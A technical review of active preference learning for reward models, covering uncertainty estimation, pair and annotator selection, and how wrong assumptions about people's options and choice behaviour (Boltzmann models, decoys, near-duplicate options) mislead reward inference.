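When a language model answers the same prompt twice, it often gives the same answer in different words. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Two of its 16 responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so comparing them could only reveal a preference about wording. The same batch contained a more informative pair, "positive" and "Neutral."

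Suppose 90% of a model's responses to a prompt give one answer and 10% give another. Two random responses give different answers only 18% of the time, but a batch of 16 contains both answers 81% of the time. The batch also contains 120 possible pairs. Generating the additional responses takes computing time, but the annotator still labels only one pair.

Asghari and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and chose one pair to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead used responses of widely varying quality from 30 models in 12 families.

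Comparing different responses isn't always informative, because the reward model may already have learned which one annotators prefer. The selection method therefore needs an estimate of what the reward model hasn't yet learned.

### Separating disagreement from noise

Suppose several reward models fit the labels collected so far, and each predicts a probability p that the annotator will pick the first response in a new pair. If p̄ is the average prediction, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

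p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

This is the same split as in the answer form of expected information gain, with variance in place of entropy. The average of p(1 − p) measures noise in the judgement (aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance of p measures disagreement between the reward models (epistemic uncertainty), which more labels can reduce.

The table shows four pairs, each scored by two equally credible reward models.

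| Predicted chance of picking the first response | Variance of the label | Due to noise | Due to disagreement | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.82 and 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.084 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Like volume removal, a method that picks the pair with the least predictable label can't distinguish the first pair from the last. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by picking the pair with the largest variance of p. This is close to maximising information gain, but the two criteria can rank pairs differently. When disagreement is small, the expected gain is about the variance of p divided by 1.39 · p̄(1 − p̄), so the same disagreement gives more information when the label is fairly predictable. The third pair has less disagreement than the second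 but twice the expected gain.

Some methods use other quantities as substitutes for uncertainty about the reward. The gap between two predicted rewards indicates how predictable the label is, but doesn't distinguish noise in the human's choice from uncertainty about the reward. The entropy of the language model's responses measures how much they vary. A request for a poem will produce varied responses even if the reward model already predicts the reader's preferences perfectly.

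### Estimating disagreement in a neural network

The most common approach is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random values. Training many large networks would take a lot of compute, so the members usually share one network and differ only in a small final part, or head. Asghari and colleagues used 100 heads, which added well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each head combined a trained network with a fixed random one, so that the heads' predictions would still differ where there was little data.

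The scores from an ensemble of reward heads can vary widely even when the heads agree on how two responses compare. Suppose three heads score response A at 1, 5 and 9, and response B at 0, 4 and 8. Each head scores A one point higher than B. The heads differ only by a constant, which comparisons can't reveal. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, adds a penalty during training that keeps rewards centred around zero. Calculating disagreement from choice probabilities avoids the problem, because the constants cancel.

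Another approach keeps the network fixed and applies Bayesian statistics to the weights η of a linear last layer. If Ψ is the difference between two responses' embeddings, the variance of the predicted reward difference is approximately

Ψᵀ H⁻¹ Ψ, with H = αI + Σ p(1 − p) · ΨΨᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs and α sets the strength of the prior. H is the Fisher information plus the information in the prior. The variance is therefore large when the new responses differ in ways that earlier pairs did not. Some implementations, including the one in *RewardUQ*, omit the factor p(1 − p) to make updates cheaper. They then count a pair whose label was 98% predictable as fully as an even one, although it carries about a thirteenth of the Fisher information for the same Ψ.

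After 1,000 comparisons, at least 3,096 of the directions in a 4,096-dimensional embedding are exactly as uncertain as they were under the prior. A pair of responses can score highly because the two differ in one of these directions, even if people don't care about that difference.

*RewardUQ* tested ensembles of heads, ensembles that adjust every layer slightly, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and the Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network fixed improved substantially when they started from a reward model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs instead of a general language model. The study measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates on existing data, so it doesn't show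 which method would choose the most useful new labels.

### Searching a small part of the parameter space

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty in every layer, but only along a limited number of directions. For a network with 5,000 parameters, a full covariance matrix has 25 million entries, while a covariance matrix over 200 directions has 40,000.

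Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. The program trains a network on a small initial set of labels and records how the parameters change. It then finds the 200 directions that account for most of this movement.
2. It represents the network's parameters as θ = Az + θ₀, where θ₀ is the result of the initial training, A contains the 200 directions and z says how far to move along each one.
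3. It maintains a normal distribution over z. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, shifts the mean in proportion to the difference between the label and the predicted probability. It also reduces the variance.
4. To score a new pair, it draws 100 values of z, converts each into a complete reward model, and applies the sampled formula for expected information gain.

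Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including making robots run, twirling a pen in a hand and navigating mazes. A program labelled 60 pairs per task, with some random errors. The researchers compared the method with an ensemble of five networks, dropout and two other Bayesian approximations. With the same number of labels, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels as well as or better than the others, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. It also did well when it chose pairs at random, so part of its advantage came from learning better from each label rather than from choosing better pairs.

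Information gain was the only selection criterion that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. But in a separate test with labels from many people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. The researchers attribute this to the annotators' differing preferences, which a single normal distribution is poorly suited to represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as language models.

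### Concentrating on undecided pairs

All these estimates measure how uncertain the reward model is about a pair. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that it also matters whether this uncertainty could change which response the model predicts people will prefer.

Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the whole interval is above zero, so the predicted preference is already settled. For the second pair, it could still go either way. Zhao and Jun's greedy method labels the pair with the largest value of

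D − |estimated reward difference|,

where D is half the width of the confidence interval. The values here are −1 and 0.3, so it chooses the second pair.

They also derive an ideal allocation of labels for a learner that must predict the preferred response in every pair in a pool. It minimises the largest value of

√(Ψᵀ H⁻¹ Ψ) / |η · Ψ|

over all pairs, where H now depends on how the labels are distributed. The numerator measures uncertainty, and the denominator is the true reward difference. A traditional design that omits the denominator tries to estimate every pair equally precisely. Zhao and Jun's objective is instance-dependent, meaning that the allocation changes with the actual rewards.

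In a simple theoretical case, each of d features has its own pair of responses, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A method that considers only uncertainty needs about d/ε² labels, because it gives every pair nearly as many labels as the hardest pair requires. The greedy method needs about d + 1/ε². With 50 features and ε = 0.1, the uncertainty method needs about 5,000 labels and the greedy method about 150, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

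The true rewards are unknown in practice, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates them in rounds and drops pairs whose preferences are settled. They prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a factor of about 1.2 of a theoretical minimum if reward differences never exceed 2, and within a factor of about 7 if they can reach 4, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm finishes by asking every question again, because its confidence bound doesn't apply to answers that influenced which questions came next. Bayesian learners don't need this step if their assumptions are right.

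The main test of the greedy method used existing human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The researchers kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fixed and trained only a linear layer on its embeddings, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved less later. Always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy method. The researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of labels, so they did not produce a single figure for how many labels the greedy method saves.

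In a second test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, not people, judged the picks. They favoured the new method over all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. The round-based algorithm was tested only on synthetic data. It had settled more of the 100 pairs than the same five alternatives after 10,048 labels and again after 20,000.

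Trying to determine the better response in every pair can waste labels. If the true reward difference is 0.1, annotators pick the better response only 52.5% of the time, and it takes roughly 1,000 labels of that pair alone to be 95% sure which is better. Labels of other pairs with shared features reduce this number, but choosing the worse response would lower the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model affect the language model trained with it.

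### Good pairs to label and good pairs to train on

For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Melikidze and colleagues chose two responses from their pool of 30. A language model scored both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. They used these pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on one for the reward model. Differences below 0.008 for the DPO model and 0.02 for the reward model could be due to chance.

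| How they chose the pair | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain choice probability (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One response likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
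| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model, no labels (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave no clear advantage over random selection for the reward model, and produced a worse DPO model. Double Thompson sampling, which works like the heuristic that Vendrov and colleagues used for films, did worse than random selection on both measures. It often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little to learn from.

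DPO worked best with pairs of responses that differed greatly in quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better models than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with large differences provide a clearer signal because a judge is less likely to mislabel them. Both methods needed fewer labels, but they did not save computing time because the experiment still generated responses from many models for every prompt.

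DeltaQwen always treats the response from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the response from one with 0.6 billion. These pairs produced the best DPO model in the table but by far the worst reward model. DeltaQwen's performance dropped sharply when two alternatives replaced DPO, while random selection did much better with them than with DPO, provided that the dataset was large.

A system with a separate reward model can train the reward model and the language model on different pairs of responses. Asghari and colleagues asked for labels on the pairs where their ensemble disagreed most, and trained the language model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating both models continuously, since the standard method collected all its labels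 before changing the language model. Selecting pairs by disagreement also outperformed labelling random pairs when both methods updated continuously.

The labels in that experiment came from a larger reward model trained on human feedback, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The same simulator was also used to evaluate the final responses. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the standard one, but this projection extrapolates the standard method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

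### When random selection does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection when training with DPO. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and collected new labels as each model changed. Their active method first selected prompts with high-entropy responses, then the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. The labels came from three reward models and several versions of GPT-5. Random selection usually matched the active method and sometimes beat it. The active method also took about 20 times as long per round of selection and training.

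The clearest benefit of the active method was stability. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with one reward model as the judge, random selection reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9) because some runs collapsed, while the active method kept accuracy almost unchanged. This advantage was much smaller with the other models and did not lead to better win rates.

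A high win rate could also be misleading. When a weak reward model judged the comparisons, trained models often beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time but lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. A selection method that raised this win rate further would look successful even if the models were getting worse.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and it did not measure disagreement about the reward. *CoAct* (2026) describes a related method that prefers pairs whose order the model is least certain about, which is almost the opposite of choosing the largest reward difference. Both papers trace their methods to the same 2024 work by Muldrew and colleagues. The negative result is therefore evidence only against one substitute for information gain that takes little compute.

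Zhou and Biyik found a similar limit with their better-founded method. When they trained control policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the active methods performed similarly, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Once a reward model is good enough to produce nearly the best available behaviour, predicting labels more accurately helps little.

### Choosing who provides the label

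Annotators differ in reliability, which Liu and colleagues' review models by giving each one a separate β. In the original two-hypothesis example, a label from an annotator with β = 2 is expected to provide more than five times as much information as one from an annotator with β = 0.5.

The best pair also depends on the annotator. When the learner is measuring the strength of a single preference, the most informative pair differs in reward by 2.4/β, which is 1.2 for the reliable annotator and 4.8 for the unreliable one. A method that chooses the pair before the annotator could give a close comparison to someone who can't judge it. The review describes methods that choose both together, including one that lets reliability vary with the subject, so that a doctor might receive medical questions but not programming ones.

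With a single β, different values can also look like carelessness. If most annotators like brief answers, someone who prefers detail will seem unreliable, and a method that favours reliable annotators will select that person less often. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer must first decide whether to estimate preferences on average, for particular groups or for each person.

An annotator can also be another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and more expensive judge. A control sends DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, to separate the benefit of selecting by uncertainty from the benefit of using a stronger judge.

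### Questions written by language models

A language model can also write its own question instead of choosing from existing responses. Suppose an assistant is helping someone plan a holiday and has eight descriptions of what they might want, all of which it considers equally likely. "Do you want to be near a beach?" is a good question if the person would probably say yes under four of them and no under the other four. "Do you want to enjoy yourself?" is useless, because the answer is yes under all eight.

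*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to ask questions with high expected information gain. Earlier methods generated several candidate questions and calculated the expected gain of each during the conversation, which is slow. Kriz and colleagues do this calculation during training, so the trained model can ask questions without it. In training, the model reasons about the information it has and writes a question, then a larger model estimates how likely each answer would be under every hypothesis on a fixed list. The expected gain calculated from these estimates is the reward for reinforcement learning.

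The reward can also include the gain from later questions, so that the model learns to ask questions that are useful mainly because they make the next one more useful. Greedy selection doesn't look ahead in this way, and including later gains helped in situations where looking ahead mattered. Rewarding the expected gain also worked better than rewarding the gain from the answer actually received, which varies more by chance.

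The models trained on Twenty Questions, a game in which they had to identify a hidden item. They gathered information more effectively than models using earlier methods, including in categories they had not seen during training. They also improved on Medi-Q, a test in which a model asks about a patient before answering a medical question.

Neither test involved finding out what someone wants. The hidden item in Twenty Questions is fixed before the game starts, whereas a person planning a holiday may not have decided whether they prefer beaches or museums. The method also assigns no value to discovering a preference missing from its list of hypotheses. If the person wants to travel in all eight holiday descriptions, asking whether they would rather stay at home has no expected information gain.

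## When people's real options or choices differ from the model

A learner calculates expected information gain from its model of the person's options and how the person chooses among them. If that model is wrong, a question can have a high expected gain and still move the learner's estimate further from the true reward. Asking more questions of the same kind then makes the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

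Let p(y | r) be the probability of answer y in the learner's model, and q(y | r) the real probability. The expected gain is the average of log₂ [p(y | r) / p(y)] if answers follow p. The learner's real gain is the average of the same quantity when answers follow q:

real gain = Σ p(r) · q(y | r) · log₂ [p(y | r) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over reward functions and answers. The two averages are equal if q = p, but the real gain can be negative.

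In the original two-hypothesis example at β = 1, the expected information gain from asking "A or B?" is 0.47 bits. Suppose the person only ever looks at A, and so always picks it. The learner's probability for the true reward function then rises from 0.50 to 0.88 if A is better and falls to 0.12 if B is better. Averaged over these two cases, the log of that probability falls by 0.63 bits. The entropy of the learner's belief still drops by the expected 0.47 bits, so the drop does not reveal that the learner's model of the person is wrong.

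A wrong β, discussed earlier, is one way p and q can differ. The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had or how those options affect one another.

### An option the person never noticed

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper overlooks it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

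For example, suppose buying nothing is worth 0 and the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. In one, the shopper is thrifty and values the cheap pack at 3 and the flashy pack at 1. In the other, the shopper likes packaging and values the cheap pack at 1 and the flashy pack at 3. Let β = 1.

| | Robot assumes the shopper saw both packs | Robot knows the shopper saw only the flashy pack |
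|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from watching one visit | 0.45 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Odds after the shopper buys the flashy pack | 7.4 to 1 for liking packaging | 1.3 to 1 for liking packaging |
| Odds after the shopper buys nothing | Even | 5.7 to 1 for thrifty |

The robot with the wrong set expects to learn six times as much from the visit as it actually can. A thrifty shopper who sees only the flashy pack buys it on 73% of visits, and after three purchases this robot gives odds of 400 to 1 that the shopper likes packaging. With the right set, the robot would eventually correct this belief using the visits on which the shopper bought nothing. With the wrong set, it learns nothing from those visits because it assumes both kinds of shopper buy nothing equally often.

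### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches by how the assumed set relates to the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set. The robot can detect these cases from the choice itself and fall back on a safe behaviour.

They tested the remaining five classes in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The robot knew the value of the goal but not the person's weights on lava and on each extra step. For each class, they generated 24 random pairs of sets. A simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in the real set, and the robot interpreted it as a Boltzmann choice from the assumed set. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

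| Class | Assumed set, compared with the real one | Best option is in | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Both sets | Too high | 0.04 (0.49) |
| A2 | Larger | Both sets | Too low | −0.04 (0.49) |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Both sets | Too high | −0.001 (0.60) |
| B2 | Larger | Assumed set only | Too low | 0.23 (0.64) |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | Assumed set only | Varied | 2.06 (6.38) |

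The median regret was zero in every class, so most mismatches did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Class B3 had by far the highest mean regret because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

These disasters are possible because in B3 the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one example, the person can choose between only two trajectories, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contains that trajectory and some shorter, safer ones, but not the one the person rejected. The robot concludes that the person likes lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. In B2 the assumed set includes all the person's real options, so it also contains the worse trajectory they rejected. In A3 the person picks the best option of all, so nothing in the assumed set can be better.

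If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case and negates the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as the swapped pair. The result doesn't apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

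Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their evidence that A2 helps is weak, since a mean of −0.04 over 24 cases could easily be due to chance. Their most realistic example also counts against the advice. A simulated person considered only trajectories that end at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as an ending. The robot's assumed set included one more trajectory, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's best option was a long route through lava, and the robot misread that choice, leading to a regret of 0.67.

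Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They study people who steer an assistive robot arm with a joystick and can't always make it do what they want. Someone who wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright may spill most of it every time.

Suppose a demonstration can spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the coffee. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. In one, each extra quarter of the cup spilled adds 1 to the reward, and in the other it subtracts 1. Let β = 1. This person can't spill less than 75%, and spills exactly 75%.

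| Spills the robot thinks the person could have produced | Odds after it sees a 75% spill |
|---|---|
| All five | 7.4 to 1 that the person wants to spill |
| 75% or 100% (the real set) | 2.7 to 1 that the person wants the cup upright |
| 75% only | Even |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern is general if people never make mistakes. The best option in the real set is also best in any subset that contains it, so a robot that underestimates the set never rules out the true reward function. Underestimating is risk-averse in the sense that the robot at worst learns nothing, whereas a robot that overestimates the set may find a better option that the person couldn't have chosen, rule out the true reward function and become certain of a false one.

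The guarantee doesn't hold for people who make mistakes. At β = 1, someone who wants to empty the cup and could produce any of the five spills will stop at 75% about 23% of the time. A robot that assumes only 75% and 100% were possible will take stopping at 75% as evidence that the person wanted the cup upright.

The link between set size and confidence also depends on this assumption. In the proofs, a robot that assumes too small a choice set is underconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' experiments it was usually overconfident. A Boltzmann learner can become less sure when the set it assumes grows. In the two-hypothesis example, a choice of A raises its belief to 0.88, but only to 0.81 if it thinks the person had two identical copies of A.

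A robot can't learn a person's whole choice set just by waiting for more demonstrations, because people demonstrate what they want, not everything they can do. If a person has only two options whose rewards differ by 1, and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey generate alternatives to each demonstration that the person could probably have produced: the same motion with small errors, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands.

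They tested this on ten students, who gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The robot that used these alternatives estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than one that assumed any trajectory was possible. It also did better than a robot that considered only small errors. That robot underestimated the set too, so which alternatives a robot includes matters as well as how many. Participants rated the first robot significantly higher than both others (p < 0.01). The researchers designed every task so that people couldn't demonstrate what they wanted, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved sideways. The study therefore doesn't show how much a cautious robot loses when its user is skilled.

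The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In both papers, the damage comes from including options that were better than the person's choice but weren't available to them. Freedman and colleagues favour a large set partly because it is more likely to include the worse options that the person turned down. A designer can include those and leave out better options that the person may not have noticed or been able to carry out.

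### Red buses and blue buses

A learner that knows the right choice set can still misjudge how people choose from it. The Boltzmann model assigns too much total probability to groups of near-identical options and too little to the others, as in the earlier example of the three similar paths. In the best-known example, a commuter takes a bicycle half the time and a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus and the commuter doesn't care about colour, the model predicts one third for each option, although 50% for the bicycle and 25% for each bus would be more reasonable.

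This error can make a poor question look good. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter prefers the bicycle, but not whether it is better by 2 or by 3. At β = 1, a choice between the bicycle and one bus has an expected gain of 0.013 bits. The Boltzmann learner calculates a gain of 0.022 bits if a blue bus is added, and 0.043 bits if there are ten buses of different colours. If the commuter treats all the buses as one option, the answer can still provide only 0.013 bits.

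The learner would also misinterpret the commuter's choices. With ten buses, its model predicts that the commuter will cycle 42% of the time if the bicycle is better by 2 and 67% of the time if it is better by 3. A commuter with the weaker preference actually cycles 88% of the time, which is closer to the prediction for the stronger preference, so more queries increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

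*LESS is More* proposes a correction for trajectories, which often have many near copies. It divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories the set contains:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where s is the similarity between two trajectories' features and the sum runs over the set. Three identical trajectories then share the weight of one, while a trajectory unlike any other keeps its full weight.

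The researchers tested the model on 77 people, who each chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who took a good path went left. Another 37 people had two more good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and the corrected model predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the observed 41%, although 37 people are too few to show that the corrected model is accurate.

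In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated people chose according to that model, so correcting for similar trajectories makes inference worse if people behave as the Boltzmann model predicts. A designer also has to decide which features make trajectories similar, including some that don't affect the reward, such as which side of an obstacle a path takes.

The correction gave mixed results with a physical robot arm. The robot couldn't list every trajectory, so it used random samples as the choice set. In a task about keeping coffee away from a laptop, the corrected model's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less between samples of up to 100 trajectories than the uncorrected model's. When the researchers combined demonstrations from all 12 participants, the corrected model's conclusions varied more. The researchers measured only consistency in this experiment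 because they didn't know the participants' true rewards.

### Why optimal designs can contain the same option twice

Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, found that a design algorithm will exploit this weakness. They computed D-optimal sets of three options, each with a price and up to seven two-level features. Earlier work had found that optimal designs under the Boltzmann model can include options that differ only in price. Graßhoff and colleagues replaced that model's error distribution with a normal one but kept the errors independent. In every case they computed, the best set contained two options with the same features and price.

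An example with a single reward weight shows why this happens. As calculated earlier, the best pair of options differs in reward by 2.4 and has a Fisher information of 0.44. If the designer shows the worse option twice, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will choose it more often, so the answer seems harder to predict. Widening the reward difference to about 2.7 then raises the calculated information to 0.76. But if people treat the two copies as one option, the real information is 0.43, slightly less than for the original pair. A third copy would raise the calculated figure again.

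Graßhoff and colleagues then assumed that options which share a feature level also share the error in how the person values it, so identical options count as one. With two to seven features and a price that people judge without error, sets containing two identical options were only 54% to 56% as efficient as the best sets. The best sets still contained two fairly similar options, which differed in price and one other feature. When there was no price and the person was indifferent to every feature, the best sets spread the differences as evenly as possible among the three options.

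For pairs, the same design was optimal whether or not the errors were shared. Its two options differ in every feature, so no common feature level could produce a shared error.

### When a third option changes the other two

In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A over B. Corrections for similarity assume the opposite, that a near copy takes choices from the option it resembles. Researchers have reported the attraction effect in purchases, gambles and perceptual judgements over about forty years. According to *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, the effect with perceptual stimuli depends on people seeing, when they compare options in pairs, that A dominates the decoy and B does not.

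*DeepHalo* (2026) describes such context effects by letting an option's reward depend on the set S in which it appears:

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + Σ v_j({k, l}) + …

The first term is the value of option j on its own, the next sum contains the effect of each other option in S, and later sums contain the effects of larger groups. A decoy k for option j has v_j({k}) > 0. In the Boltzmann model, every term after the first is zero. Estimating the extra terms takes a lot of data, since with ten options there are already 90 effects of one option on another.

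Designers can easily overlook a decoy in a question, because adding a dominated option barely reduces the calculated information gain. Suppose a decoy makes A more attractive by 0.5. A person who prefers B by 0.5 will then choose A and B equally often, and a Boltzmann learner will infer that they are indifferent, even if the question is repeated many times with the same decoy.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for these effects in language models that judge text. They gave each judge three answers to choose from, the third from a model closely related to one that wrote another answer. When they pooled the choices across prompts, the third answer took votes mostly from the related model's answer. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

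*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI system that picks from a list of options, on classification tasks. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the correct label and its main rival. An option similar to the rival took probability from the rival, the reverse of the attraction effect. In one dataset, adding a near copy changed Jev's top choice for 15% of items, compared with 5% to 6% for other additions. Replacing human annotators with AI judges therefore doesn't make choices independent of the menu. These experiments don't show whether people react the same way to a third AI response.

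### Near copies in pairs of AI responses

The evidence from people comes from choices between two options. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and it scores the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of its votes from 2023 and 2024. For votes between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), so the votes were more decisive than predicted. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

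For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. This is probably because similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people judge them on the few details that differ. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. For versions of the same model, the size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties, which were more common between related models (44% of votes) than unrelated ones (35%).

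Offering only two options removes the influence of a third, but a single β may still not fit every pair. A learner that uses one would underestimate how reliable comparisons between near copies are and overestimate the reward difference behind a clear result. Bakshi and colleagues roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models by adding four to six parameters. They couldn't establish that the correction, when held fixed, improves these predictions for newly released models. They also leave open whether reward models have the same problem, because Arena scores average over many prompts, while a reward model scores each response to a given prompt.

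### Answers without a settled preference

All these models assume that the person has a reward function before being asked the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct an answer on the spot from the wording and context. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their errors leaned in particular directions, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out in a majority vote.

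Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choice. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly replaced the response they had chosen with the one they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This suggests that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to check them. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because someone who overlooks a swap may still have chosen carefully.

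Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With the smaller of two models, reversing the labels of the closest pairs changed 40% of the learned preferences, while reversing those of the clearest pairs changed 23%. This matters for active learning because methods that select undecided pairs will collect many close ones. Expected information gain gives little weight to a pair that is close under every plausible reward function, but it can't detect a pair on which the reward models disagree but the annotator has no stable preference.

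### Remedies and their costs

Offering only pairs of options removes decoys and makes it harder to overlook an option, but it gives up the extra information that larger sets can provide. Designers who keep larger sets can at least remove duplicates and obvious decoys before calculating the expected information gain.

**Making the options explicit** addresses the peanut problem. An interface can require people to open every option before choosing, and can vary the order so that people who habitually pick the first one don't always choose the same option. Both take time or attention, and neither works for demonstrations, which have too many alternatives to display. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead look for unlikely combinations of choice and choice set, and check its assumptions with the person. In the coffee example, it could ask "Could you have kept the cup more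 upright?" before treating the spill as deliberate.

Designers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three studies of whether this is possible without changing what people want. Training annotators to choose this way takes up their time, and designers need some way to check that the training has changed only how annotators answer.

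**Random checks** mix some randomly chosen queries in with the selected ones and compare the answers with the learner's predictions. Selected queries alone are a poor test because the learner chose them using the model being tested. By a standard calculation, about 50 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a large error, such as the one in the grid experiment, where an option predicted to attract 23% of people really attracted 41%. Detecting a smaller one, such as the difference between 60.3% and 64.7% for the two Llama models, would take about 950 answers. If one query in ten is random and random queries are half as informative as selected ones, the checks reduce the information the learner expects to gain by 5%.

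**Uncertainty over choice models** means keeping several models of choice and updating their probabilities along with those of the reward functions. Suppose the learner in the bus example gives equal probability to the Boltzmann model and to one that counts all the buses as a single option. The question with ten buses now has an expected gain of 0.023 bits about the commuter's preference, which is about half the Boltzmann figure but still more than the 0.013 bits from a simple pair. It also has an expected gain of 0.14 bits about which choice model is right, so it is a reasonable question to ask early on, provided the learner updates its beliefs about both the preference and the choice model.

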